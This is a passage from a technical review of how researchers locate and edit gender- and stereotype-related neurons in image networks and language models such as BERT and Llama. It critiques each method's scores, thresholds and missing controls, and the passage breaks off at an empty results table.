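Unsurprisingly, then, most neurons passed. Zhang and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network that identifies celebrities. In its five deepest layers, 7,435 of 9,728 neurons passed for gender, with the share in each layer ranging from 65.23% to 99.41%. In a ResNet-50 network that estimates age, 5,604 of 5,632 passed. About 5% would pass by chance alone. Most of the H values were low and a few were very high. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the highest value was 646 for gender and 9,309 for race, on different neurons.

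The number of gender neurons in this layer depends on the cut-off, falling from 3,272 at 3.84 to none at 650. Almost everything in a large network correlates at least slightly with gender, so a significance test can't pick out a special group of neurons. A researcher has to decide how large a difference should count.

A high H also does not necessarily indicate a special response to gender. CycleGAN may alter some faces more than others, and a heavily altered face will tend to change most activations as well as the prediction. Neurons that respond to skin texture or lighting could therefore have a high H. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation can affect lighting and the features that identify a person. This makes the celebrity task a strange test of fairness, because a network that gives a different name to a man's face redrawn as a woman's has not obviously treated anyone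 unfairly.

### Counting how often a neuron is active

Researchers who study language models often compare whole collections of text instead of matched pairs. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score for finding neurons that specialise in one language, and Gamboa and colleagues adapted it to bias. It starts with the activation probability p, the share of cases in which the neuron's activation is above zero, for each kind of text. Dividing each p by their sum gives proportions p′ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these proportions:

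APE = −Σ p′ log p′

Entropy is highest when a neuron is equally active on every kind of text and lowest when it is active on only one, so the method selects neurons with low scores. Here are five invented neurons, with natural logarithms:

| Neuron | Gender-biased text | Age-biased text | Neutral text | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
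| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Neuron A is the kind of neuron the method is meant to find, while neuron B has the maximum entropy for three kinds of text. Neuron C is active 30 percentage points more often on gender-biased text, but its entropy is nearly as high as B's because the score depends on ratios. Neuron D is almost never active, yet it has the same entropy as A. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that uniformly inactive neurons trivially get a low entropy, so it requires a minimum activity. Neuron E is selective for neutral text, and Gamboa and colleagues exclude such neurons.

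The score ignores how strongly a neuron activates. An activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 5.

Tang and colleagues take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and require an activation probability in the top 5% for at least one language. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has about 2.29 million neurons, this gives around 23,000 language-specific neurons. That total follows from the 1% cutoff, so it doesn't measure how many specialised neurons exist.

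The selected neurons affect the output, at least for languages. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, while zeroing random neurons left it almost unchanged at 4.22. Zeroing the French neurons also lowered the rating for Spanish, from 3.51 to 2.29, so their effect was not limited to French.

A score that works for languages may not work for gender. Texts in French and Chinese have few words in common, whereas a sentence about a woman can match a sentence about a man in all but one or two words. Even for languages, the score may pick up something more superficial than intended. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, and suggested shared characters as the reason. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026)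 uses the same entropy score and reaches the stronger conclusion stated in its title.

The version for bias has a more serious problem with its texts. Gamboa and colleagues used stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs as biased text and sentences from Wikipedia as neutral text. Unlike an encyclopedia entry, "Women are always too sensitive about things" is short and informal, expresses an opinion, and is about people in general. A neuron that responds to any of these properties, rather than to the stereotype, could look like a bias neuron. Comparing gender-biased with age-biased sentences removes some differences in style but not the difference in topic, so a neuron that responds to every mention of women could still be mistaken for a bias neuron.

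The other half of CrowS-Pairs would provide a tighter comparison because it contains the same sentences with a different group. If a neuron were more active for "women are too sensitive" than for "men are too sensitive", informal style could not explain the difference. Separating the stereotype from the word "women" would also require sentences about women that express no stereotype. These weaknesses may help explain why zeroing the entropy-selected neurons reduced BBQ bias less than zeroing neurons chosen by a gradient method.

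### Feminine, masculine and neutral text

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) introduces a score designed specifically for gender and applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, each feed-forward neuron's output is the product of two numbers, a gate that passes through the activation function and a second value that the gate scales up or down. The paper records this product, whereas Tang and colleagues check only whether the gate is positive.

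They compare each category of text (feminine, masculine or neutral) with the other two combined, using three measures:

d = (μ − μ′) / √((σ² + σ′²) / 2)

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′))

r = (μ − μ′) / (|μ′| + ε)

For the category in question, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation, and p is the share of tokens on which the activation is positive. Primed symbols refer to the other two categories, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

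The first measure, Cohen's d, is large when the difference between groups is large compared with the neuron's ordinary variation. The second, the difference in log-odds, is large when the neuron is active more often for one group than the other. The third, r, measures the proportional difference, so it can be large for neurons that are almost inactive for the other group. For example, mean activations of 0.002 and 0.0005 give an r of about 3, although both are tiny.

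Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0.5 on feminine text and 0.3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both, and is active on 20% of feminine tokens and 11% of other tokens. Then d is 0.5, Δ is 0.70 and r is 0.67. You et al. normalise these three measures and combine them into one exclusivity score. They assign a neuron to the category where it scores highest if d is at least 0.5, Δ is at least 0.7 and the neuron is active on at least 8% of that category's tokens. The example neuron would just qualify as feminine.

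These thresholds allow a lot of overlap. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means a random feminine token activates the neuron more than a random other token 64% of the time. The activity requirement may exclude some highly specific neurons. Sentences in the larger dataset average about 20 tokens, so a neuron that was active only on a single "she" in each sentence would have an activity of about 5% and fail the requirement.

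Language models wrote the text. For the larger dataset, InclusiveGender, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences per category, each with one term from a list and at least one matching pronoun. The sentences are not matched across categories. In the prompt's examples, an ad-woman reviews her presentation before sending it to her manager, while an ad-man revises his campaign proposal. Such differences may average out over thousands of sentences, unless GPT-4o tends to give women and men different activities. If it wrote about caring more often in the feminine sentences, a neuron that responds to caring could be classed as feminine.

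The original sentences in the smaller dataset, GCGender, contain adjectives stereotypical of one gender. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the neutral versions, with instructions to replace the adjectives as well as the gendered words. For example, "daring boy" should become "adventurous child". A neuron that distinguishes the two versions might therefore be responding to "daring" rather than to "boy".

To test the neurons, You and colleagues asked each model to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. When the target was feminine, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons and left the feminine ones on. They then counted words from three lists and compared their share of all words with the share in the unmodified model's output. The method succeeds, by their criterion, if words of the target gender hold steady or increase and the other two kinds decrease. These are the shares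 of target words on InclusiveGender:

| Target | Qwen2.5, unmodified | Qwen2.5, masked | Llama 3.1, unmodified | Llama 3.1, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 7.98% | 8.15% | 7.55% | 8.44% |
| Masculine | 5.91% | 5.93% | 13.22% | 13.55% |
| Neutral | 14.19% | 14.42% | 22.44% | 22.13% |

Across both models and datasets, You and colleagues report 36 changes for their method. All are smaller than one percentage point, and 28 are smaller than 0.2 points. The largest, for feminine rewrites by Llama, is about one extra feminine word in every eight responses.

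According to the changes the paper reports, the method meets the criterion in nine of twelve settings, but the percentages in the appendix support only seven of these. In Llama's masculine rewrites on InclusiveGender, the share of feminine words rose from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the paper gives the change as −0.65. In Qwen's masculine rewrites on GCGender, the shares of all three kinds of words rose.

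There was no comparison with random neurons, so it's unclear whether switching off any set of the same size would cause similar changes. The results also depend on the thresholds. For feminine rewrites on GCGender, a Δ threshold of 0.7 increased the share of feminine words by 0.07 points, while a threshold of 0.5 reduced it by 0.07. You and colleagues chose the setting with the best trade-off, and its results are identical to those they report for Qwen in the main comparison. Choosing the thresholds on one set of sentences and testing them on another would make the results more convincing.

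Two alternative methods, the entropy score and sNeuron-TST, produced larger changes, often in the wrong direction. sNeuron-TST picks the most active neurons for each category and removes those that overlap. With Qwen and a feminine target on InclusiveGender, it reduced the share of feminine words from 7.98% to 4.18%, but only because responses grew from roughly 26 to 54 words. The number of feminine words per response rose from 2.10 to 2.27. Masking evidently disrupted the model, but the word count doesn't show that it made the text less feminine.

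Human ratings of the new method are more favourable. Two raters judged 200 examples without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The first rater found the correct gender in 85.4% of the unmodified outputs and 99.0% of the masked ones, and the second found it in 86.9% and 94.4%. The share of outputs judged to keep the original meaning rose from 98.0% to 100% with masking for the first rater but fell from 93.4% to 85.9% for the second.

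A small change in word counts can matter to a rater if it corrects a sentence. For example, the unmodified model turned a police officer into "the police", while the masked model wrote "policewoman". But the masked model sometimes changed too much. When asked to make a sentence about a fireman feminine, it also turned the rescued child into a girl. The ratings are good evidence that masking changed the wording, though this test, too, had no random neurons for comparison. They have little bearing on bias, because a model that writes "she" when asked for a feminine sentence is following instructions.

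### One changed word and a few dozen neurons

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, returned to matched pairs and tested the selected neurons on a measure of bias. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts and 100 pairs of Spanish ones, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In one pair, a man or a woman approaches an officer in the street, and the prompt breaks off after "The officer assumed". Both versions have the same number of tokens. The score is

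BiasScore = (1/|P|) Σ |mean(a⁽¹⁾) − mean(a⁽²⁾)|

P is the set of prompt pairs, and each mean is the neuron's average activation over all tokens in a prompt. Like NeuronFair's formula, this one takes the absolute value for each pair before averaging, which affects the ranking. With five prompt pairs, a neuron that is 0.3 more active for "woman" in every pair scores 0.3. A neuron that is 0.4 more active for "woman" in three pairs and 0.4 less active in the other two scores 0.4, so it ranks higher even though its average preference for "woman" is only 0.08.

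Matched prompts exclude most differences in style and topic, but they don't show that a neuron responds to demographic words in particular, because replacing any word changes many activations. Pairs that differ in an unrelated word would have provided a baseline. Some of the neurons do seem to respond to word changes in general. In the two Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for one category overlapped with the top 1% for another by 0.20 to 0.32 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with about 0.005 for random sets. Gender produced the weakest signal of the five categories, 3 to 11 times weaker than the strongest.

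Martra and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the top neurons. Their most detailed results are on religious bias, which they measured with the English BBQ. A positive BBQ score means the answers favour stereotypes.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
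| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on the others, and zeroing 40 increased bias on both kinds. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons slightly increased bias, while zeroing 20 removed most of it on ambiguous questions and reversed it on the rest. Martra and colleagues call this bidirectional destabilisation and present it as evidence that the neurons are causally relevant.

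These changes come from a small number of answers. All the ambiguous scores are multiples of 1/600, which suggests there were 600 questions. If so, each score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by 600. In the larger model, this difference fell from 36 answers to 9. As few as 14 answers changing from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped could account for the drop.

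The controls don't show whether these particular neurons matter. On five general tests, the smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance, and a prompt about the capital of France still produced "Paris". Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability rely on separable circuits. But 40 neurons are 0.031% of the smaller model's total, and removing any 40 might do as little damage. The team did not zero random neurons, or equally active neurons with low scores, so we can't tell how much zeroing other neurons would have changed the BBQ scores.

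Results from Salamandra-2B, a model trained extensively on Spanish, suggest that the effects were not specific to the chosen category. Its religion score on the Spanish test was −9.72% with no neurons zeroed. Zeroing five neurons that the researchers had selected for age moved it to −14.81%, and zeroing 20 moved it to −7.87%. The first shift, of about five points, is larger than the biggest drop on ambiguous religion questions in the English table.

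Salamandra-2B was also the only model in which Martra and colleagues zeroed gender neurons. In one example, a girl says she wants to be a pilot. The original model wrote that the adults felt sorry for her. With five gender neurons zeroed, it wrote that they thought it was a great idea but couldn't imagine the little girl flying. Martra and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate different effects, so this one can't show how often such an improvement occurs. In another example, zeroing five race neurons in the smaller Llama model introduced hostility towards a Latino family, but the same change made a police officer's words to a Black man less violent.

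### Selective neurons with little effect

Zeroing the top religion neuron in the smaller Llama model had little effect. The neuron scored 32% higher than the next one, yet zeroing it raised the overall BBQ score by only 0.12 points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 0.07 on the others. For five of nine test prompts, the model produced exactly the same text as before. Martra and colleagues suggest that the rest of the circuit compensates for the missing neuron. Alternatively, the neuron may never have had much influence on these answers.

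A neuron's influence also depends on its outgoing weights, as the repair of the income classifier's head showed. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 for women and 0 for men, and an outgoing weight of 0.01. It adds 0.02 to the difference between women's and men's output scores. Neuron B has activations of 1.1 for women and 1.0 for men, and a weight of 5, so it adds 0.5. A selectivity score ranks A far above B, although B contributes 25 times as much. In a language model, later layers may not pass the effect on, and even if they do, it may be too small to change the model's answer.

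Neurons can also cancel each other out. If two neurons are equally active for women, inactive for men, and have outgoing weights of 3 and −3, their effects on the output cancel. Zeroing just one of them creates a difference between men and women. This is one way removing selective neurons can increase bias. Bias did increase when Martra and colleagues zeroed 40 neurons.

They attribute the mixed results to their use of absolute values, and propose a signed score based on prompts for which the biased response is known in advance. This would separate neurons that are more active in the biased case from those that are less active. But the score alone would not predict the effect of switching a neuron off, because a neuron that is more active for a biased response may be suppressing that response. In the example with weights of 3 and −3, the two neurons have the same activations and differ only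 in their effect on the output.

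## Attributing a gap in the output to neurons with gradients

To tell apart two neurons with the same activations but outgoing weights of 3 and −3, a score has to take the output into account. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron does this. It is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes, and computing it for every neuron takes only one backward pass through the network.

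A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current activation, so it can be misleading. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 3 increases the probability of a word from 0.10 to 0.90, and that the probability then levels off. If the activation is 5, the gradient is close to zero, even though setting the activation to 0 would reduce the probability to 0.10.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this problem. The method moves the inputs x gradually from a baseline x′, usually zero, to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way. The score of input i is

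IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradients between 0 and 3 contribute the full 0.80. With several inputs, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method divides the whole change in the output among them. Damai Dai and colleagues later treated the neurons of BERT as the inputs and looked for those that raise the probability of a correct fact, such as "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

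### The gap between two group words

A neuron that raises the probability of "female" may raise the probability of "male" just as much. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, therefore attributed the gap between the two probabilities instead of either one alone. They gave BERT and two related models sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___" and scored each feed-forward neuron by its integrated gap gradient:

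IG²(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁ | αw̄) − P(d₂ | αw̄)| / ∂w dα

Here w is the neuron's activation at the blank, w̄ is its ordinary value for that sentence, and d₁ and d₂ are the two group words. To approximate the integral, Liu and colleagues evaluate the gradient at 20 equally spaced values:

IG²(w) ≈ (w̄ / 20) × Σₖ₌₁²⁰ (gradient of the gap at kw̄ / 20)

Take a neuron with an activation of 2. Suppose that setting it to some other value v, and leaving everything else alone, gives these probabilities:

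P(female) = 0.30 + 0.03v²
P(male) = 0.24 − 0.02v²

The gap is then 0.06 + 0.05v², and its gradient is 0.10v. The 20 values of v go from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, so the gradients go from 0.01 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01. The gradients add up to 2.10, and multiplying by 2/20 gives a score of 0.21. The exact integral is 0.20. The approximation is slightly too high because it uses the gradient at the upper end of each step, where the gradient is largest.

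### Zeroing the neuron gives the same number

At the neuron's ordinary activation of 2, the gap is 0.26. With the neuron at zero, it is 0.06. The difference is 0.20, exactly the value of the integral, and the same holds for any neuron. If G(v) is the gap when the neuron has the value v, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

w̄ × ∫₀¹ G′(αw̄) dα = G(w̄) − G(0)

The absolute value puts a kink in G wherever the two probabilities cross, but the result still holds. So with the formula as written, a neuron's exact score is how much the gap shrinks when only that neuron is set to zero.

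Zeroing would also get the number with less computation than scaling each neuron separately. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 neurons. Scaling each one separately in 20 steps takes 737,280 gradient evaluations per sentence, whereas zeroing each one takes 36,864 ordinary runs of the model. Gradients save time only if a program scales all the neurons in a layer together, because one backward pass then gives the gradients for the whole layer, and the network needs only 240 evaluations. This layer-wide shortcut is therefore likely in practice. The printed formula doesn't show which version the released code runs, and the two versions can rank neurons differently.

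Suppose two neurons a and b each have an activation of 1, and the gap is 0.1 × (a + b − ab). Either neuron alone produces the full gap of 0.1, so zeroing one doesn't change the gap, and the formula as written gives both a score of 0. If both activations are instead scaled together from 0 to 1, each neuron has a gradient of 0.1 × (1 − α) at scale α and gets a score of 0.05. These layer-wide scores add up to the effect of zeroing both neurons, but they no longer give the effect of zeroing just one.

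The absolute value in the formula can hide a large effect in either version. If zeroing a neuron changes the gap from 0.20 in favour of "female" to 0.20 in favour of "male", the neuron's score is 0, even though the balance has shifted by 0.40.

### The same prompts and new ones

Liu and colleagues built their prompts from 17 sentence templates, 19 pairs of groups and 600 adjectives. There are 100 adjectives of each of six kinds, such as negative ("lonely"), positive ("clever") and negative superlative ("loneliest"). Each combination of a pair of groups and a kind of adjective is a condition with 1,700 prompts, which gives 114 conditions and 193,800 prompts. Some pairs are odd choices for measuring bias. For example, "liberal" and "communism" are different parts of speech, so a model may assign one a higher probability for grammatical reasons.

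They counted a neuron as a social bias neuron if its score was at least 20% of the highest score in the model. They then zeroed or doubled these neurons' activations. Their main example comes from FairBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa already trained on text that counters stereotypes. For "female" and "male" with negative adjectives, zeroing the activations reduced the gap by 22.98%, and doubling them increased it by 29.05%. Changing an equal number of other neurons, chosen at random, had little effect.

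The reduction is weak confirmation, because a high score already means that zeroing the neuron shrinks the gap on those prompts, so the test largely repeats the measurement that selected the neurons. Zeroing several neurons at once also tests whether their effects combine, and it would reveal a poor approximation of the integral. But random neurons are an easy comparison, since most neurons have scores near zero and therefore have little effect. The increase after doubling is better evidence, because the scores only cover activations between zero and the ordinary value and don't determine what happens beyond it.

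A neuron can also have a high score because of something peculiar to the prompts. It might respond to the phrase "the gender of this person", for instance, and have no role in ordinary sentences about women. Only text that played no part in the selection can rule this out. Liu and colleagues used the sentences in StereoSet for this purpose. The table shows the stereotype score (ideally 50), the percentage of meaningful choices, here called the language score (ideally 100), and ICAT, which combines the two:

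ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Stereotype score | Language score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| | Chosen by the gap | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| | Chosen by single words | 51.01 | 31.47 | 30.83 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| | Chosen by the gap | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
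| | Chosen by single words | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
| FairBERTa | None | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| | Chosen by the gap | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |
| | Chosen by single words | 52.27 | 37.36 | 35.66 |

Zeroing the gap neurons moved the models' stereotype scores 40% to 61% of the way to the ideal and lowered their language ability scores by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence than the shrinking gap, because the sentences were new. The StereoSet results lack a comparison with random neurons, which would make the evidence stronger still.

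The "single words" rows cover the neurons that ordinary integrated gradients select for either group word. Zeroing these neurons brought the stereotype score even closer to 50, but the models then ranked meaningless sentences above meaningful ones about two thirds of the time.

Liu and colleagues also counted the bias neurons. BERT had an average of 14.57 for ethnicity and 1.09 for gender. Because the threshold depends on the highest score, at least one neuron always qualifies when any score is positive, however small the gap. An average of 1.09 means that usually only the top neuron qualified for gender. That neuron doesn't necessarily produce the whole gap, since more than three quarters of the gap remained in the FairBERTa example.

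The relative threshold also undermines a comparison between models. RoBERTa had 10.35 bias neurons on average and FairBERTa had 10.06. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on fairer text moves bias neurons without reducing their number. But the number above the threshold would have been the same even if that training had halved every score. The change in location is more informative. The share of bias neurons in the first two layers rose from 2.9% in RoBERTa to 26.0% in FairBERTa, while the share in the last layer fell from 36.4% to 26.4%.

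The neurons were also specific to the condition. For political groups, BERT had an average of 3.49 such neurons. Of these, 2.31 stayed the same when only the sentence template changed, which suggests that the method picks up more than the wording of a template. Different conditions shared an average of 0.01 neurons, which makes it hard to speak of a general political bias neuron. Gamboa and colleagues later applied the gap method to larger models and other languages.

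### One to three neurons per stereotype

*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026) went back to attributing a single word's probability. Voria and colleagues extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, each consisting of a group, a relation and a trait, such as young people lacking a work ethic. GPT-4o mini wrote ten sentences for each stereotype with the group left out, for example "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic." For each neuron, the researchers computed the integrated gradient of the missing group's probability, then kept the neurons that ranked high across the ten sentences.

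Voria and colleagues tested four versions of BERT and found an average of 1.28 to 2.49 neurons per stereotype. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave 5 to 88. They conclude that stereotypes are concentrated in a few neurons rather than spread through the network. But the count depends on the threshold and on the requirement that a neuron recur across sentences. If 1,000 neurons each contributed a little to a stereotype and two contributed somewhat more, the procedure could report only those two.

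Without a second group for comparison, a neuron could also qualify by raising the probability of "young people" in any sentence. A simple check would be to score the neurons on sentences that say young people work hard. If the same neurons had high scores there, they would represent the group and not the stereotype. The difference matters because StereoSet's language score collapsed when Liu and colleagues zeroed their single-word neurons.

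Voria and colleagues then zeroed the neurons for each of nine categories of bias, between 13 and 18 neurons on average. They measured perplexity, which doubles when the probability of the correct word halves. They used prompts from other categories as controls.

| Model | Rise in perplexity, target prompts | Rise in perplexity, control prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 93% | 30% |
| BERT base, uncased | 134% | 103% |
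| BERT large, cased | 71% | 31% |
| BERT large, uncased | 75% | 42% |

The rise on the target prompts, like the shrinking gap, is close to guaranteed because the researchers chose neurons that support the missing word and then removed them. The comparison with the control prompts is more useful. In three of the models, the effect was about twice as large or more on the target prompts, but in the uncased base model the damage was nearly as large for unrelated stereotypes. Voria and colleagues also tested the larger cased model on texts from software development. Zeroing the neurons made it less accurate at classifying sentiment and tone when it had not been trained for those tasks, but did not affect versions that had.

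### Nurses, guards and the start of the sentence

A gradient score measures how much a neuron matters to the output, but not how its influence reaches the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) traces that route in Llama-7B for two short texts. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among possible next words and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th.

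Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its outgoing weights, to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation. Yu and Ananiadou measure the contribution v of a neuron by sending the hidden state straight to the output layer with and without it:

importance = log p(word | h + A + v) − log p(word | h + A)

Here h is the hidden state from the previous layer and A is the output of the attention block. This needs no gradients, but it leaves out what later layers do with the contribution, so it favours neurons near the end of the network. For early neurons, Yu and Ananiadou instead measure how well the outgoing weights match the incoming weights of important later units. They also divide attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, into units they call attention neurons.

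Four of the units with high scores in both texts form a path from the occupation to the predicted word. Activations in this model can be negative, and a negative activation lowers the probability of the words that a positive one would make more likely.

| Unit | Words it raises when positive | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | "herself", "woman" | 0.15 | −0.04 |
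| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | "himself", "male" | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, attention neuron | "himself", "gentleman" | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | "herself", "mother" | 1.09 | −0.03 |

All four units favour female words for "nurse" and male words for "guard", so none of them is specific to one gender. The neurons in layers 11 and 14 react to the occupation, the attention neuron carries the information to the end of the text, and the neuron in layer 20 reacts to what arrives there. Yu and Ananiadou call all four "gender neurons".

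Two texts are too few to show how common this path is. In a wider check, Yu and Ananiadou scored neurons on 1,000 sentences about everyday traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. The ten neurons with the highest average scores were among the top 300 for an individual sentence more than 60% of the time. This figure fell towards 30% for longer lists of neurons, which means that many lower-ranked neurons mattered only for particular words.

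Some of the highest-scoring neurons cannot distinguish a nurse from a guard. They respond strongly to the start token, a marker placed before every text. Llama computes the activations at each token from only that token and earlier ones, so activations at the start token are identical for both sentences. Yu and Ananiadou call these general neurons. Zeroing two of them in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. The model also began to answer 3 + 5 with 1. Both neurons stayed in the top ten even when scores were averaged over 1,000 sentences.

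General neurons can distort gap scores too. If zeroing a neuron damages the model so badly that the probabilities of "female" and "male" both fall to 0.01, the gap disappears and the neuron gets a high score. Something similar happened when Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 50 neurons with the largest activations in Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. The average difference between the model's scores for male and female versions of test sentences fell from 1.16 to 0.13. But its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, fell from 77.8% to 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

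Their own editing method guards against such damage. It starts with 150 high-scoring units and discards those that act at the start token. It then zeroes the rest one at a time, measures the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and selects 50.

| Llama-7B | StereoSet ICAT | Male–female difference | Reading accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
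| 50 units chosen with safeguards | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 units chosen by importance alone | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Retrained on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The safeguards preserved the model's abilities but left most of the bias in place. Units that strongly affect gender bias seem to be needed for other things too, at least when zeroed permanently. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, argue for masking neurons only temporarily, since a neuron that amplifies bias in one conversation may carry legitimate information in another.

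### One vector in place of 2,000 biographies

Zeroing each of n neurons on each of m sentences takes n × m runs. GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, so testing them all on 2,000 sentences would take about 369 million runs. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) reduces this to one run per neuron by averaging the sentences first.

They took 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens and texts. The result is a single list of 1,280 numbers, which they call a concept vector. They made another for stereotypically female professions. They then fed each vector into the model as if it were the embedding of a word, zeroed the neurons one at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of gendered words. The score for a male-stereotype neuron is

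E = Σ_male words |Δ log p| − Σ_female words |Δ log p|

The score is high if zeroing the neuron affects words such as "he" and "father" more than "she" and "mother". Because the score uses absolute values, a neuron that suppresses "he" can score as high as one that promotes it. The method also measures the output directly after the neuron's layer, so it misses effects that pass through later layers. In normal use, the model never receives an averaged last-layer state as input, so it may respond to one differently than to the original biographies.

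Zeroing the top neurons nevertheless had a striking effect on the model's performance on real text. Kavuri and colleagues zeroed them and then asked the model to identify the gender of people in biographies. The table shows its accuracy.

| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.37% | 95.08% | 3.28 |
| 1 male | 69.20% | 98.56% | 29.37 |
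| 11 male | 5.00% | 99.21% | 94.21 |
| 1 female | 97.64% | 13.93% | 83.72 |
| 11 female | 96.52% | 2.90% | 93.63 |

A single neuron can evidently have a strong effect on a model's use of gendered words. The original model treated men and women almost equally on this task. Without the male neurons, it identified nearly everyone as a woman and lost factual information about gender, so removing them did not reduce bias.

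Kavuri and colleagues also tested the neurons on 561 pairs of sentences from IndiBias, a dataset of stereotypes in India. The unmodified model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61.3% of pairs. Zeroing 11 male neurons lowered this to 50.3%, and zeroing 11 female neurons lowered it to 50.1%. These sentences weren't used to select the neurons, so the result isn't just a product of the selection. But the two sets of neurons had almost the same effect on stereotypes, even though they had opposite effects on the biographies. General damage to the model could also produce this pattern. The IndiBias results don't include a language test or a comparison with random neurons, which would help to rule this out.

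### Moving to the end of the network

Lin, Li and colleagues raised two objections to the gap method in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (February 2026). They argue that neurons in the early layers of a deep model contribute little to the final output, because later layers transform or suppress their influence, so changing them is an inefficient way to reduce bias. The method also compares only two groups at a time. It can attribute a gap between "driver" and "doctor", or between "waiter" and "lawyer", but it misses a bias between drivers and waiters unless someone adds that pair.

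Their alternative works on the last hidden state, which the model converts into word probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Lin and colleagues call these numbers neurons, although each is a sum of contributions from all layers, not a value inside a feed-forward block. They score each neuron with integrated gradients in two ways, called forward and backward.

The forward method describes a person with a word such as "sensitive" and asks the model to name the person's group. It then attributes 1/H to neurons, where H is the entropy of the probabilities for all the groups. This value rises as the model becomes more certain. It is 1.44 if "female" and "male" each have a probability of 0.5, and 3.08 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The same formula works for any number of groups. To choose words that provoke strong bias, Lin and colleagues search a list of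 candidates for those with the lowest entropy. For gender in Llama-3.1, these words include "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".

The backward method gives the model the group and asks it to choose the adjective or noun. It attributes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when every group gets the same word probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. In both methods, Lin and colleagues then set the top-scoring 10% to 40% of the numbers to a constant between −2 and 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, this overwrites about 400 to 1,600 numbers, a far larger intervention than zeroing a few neurons.

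They compared the methods on sentences from the WinoBias dataset, such as "The developer argued with the designer because ___ did not like the design." The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model chose the stereotyped pronoun and how often it chose the other one.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
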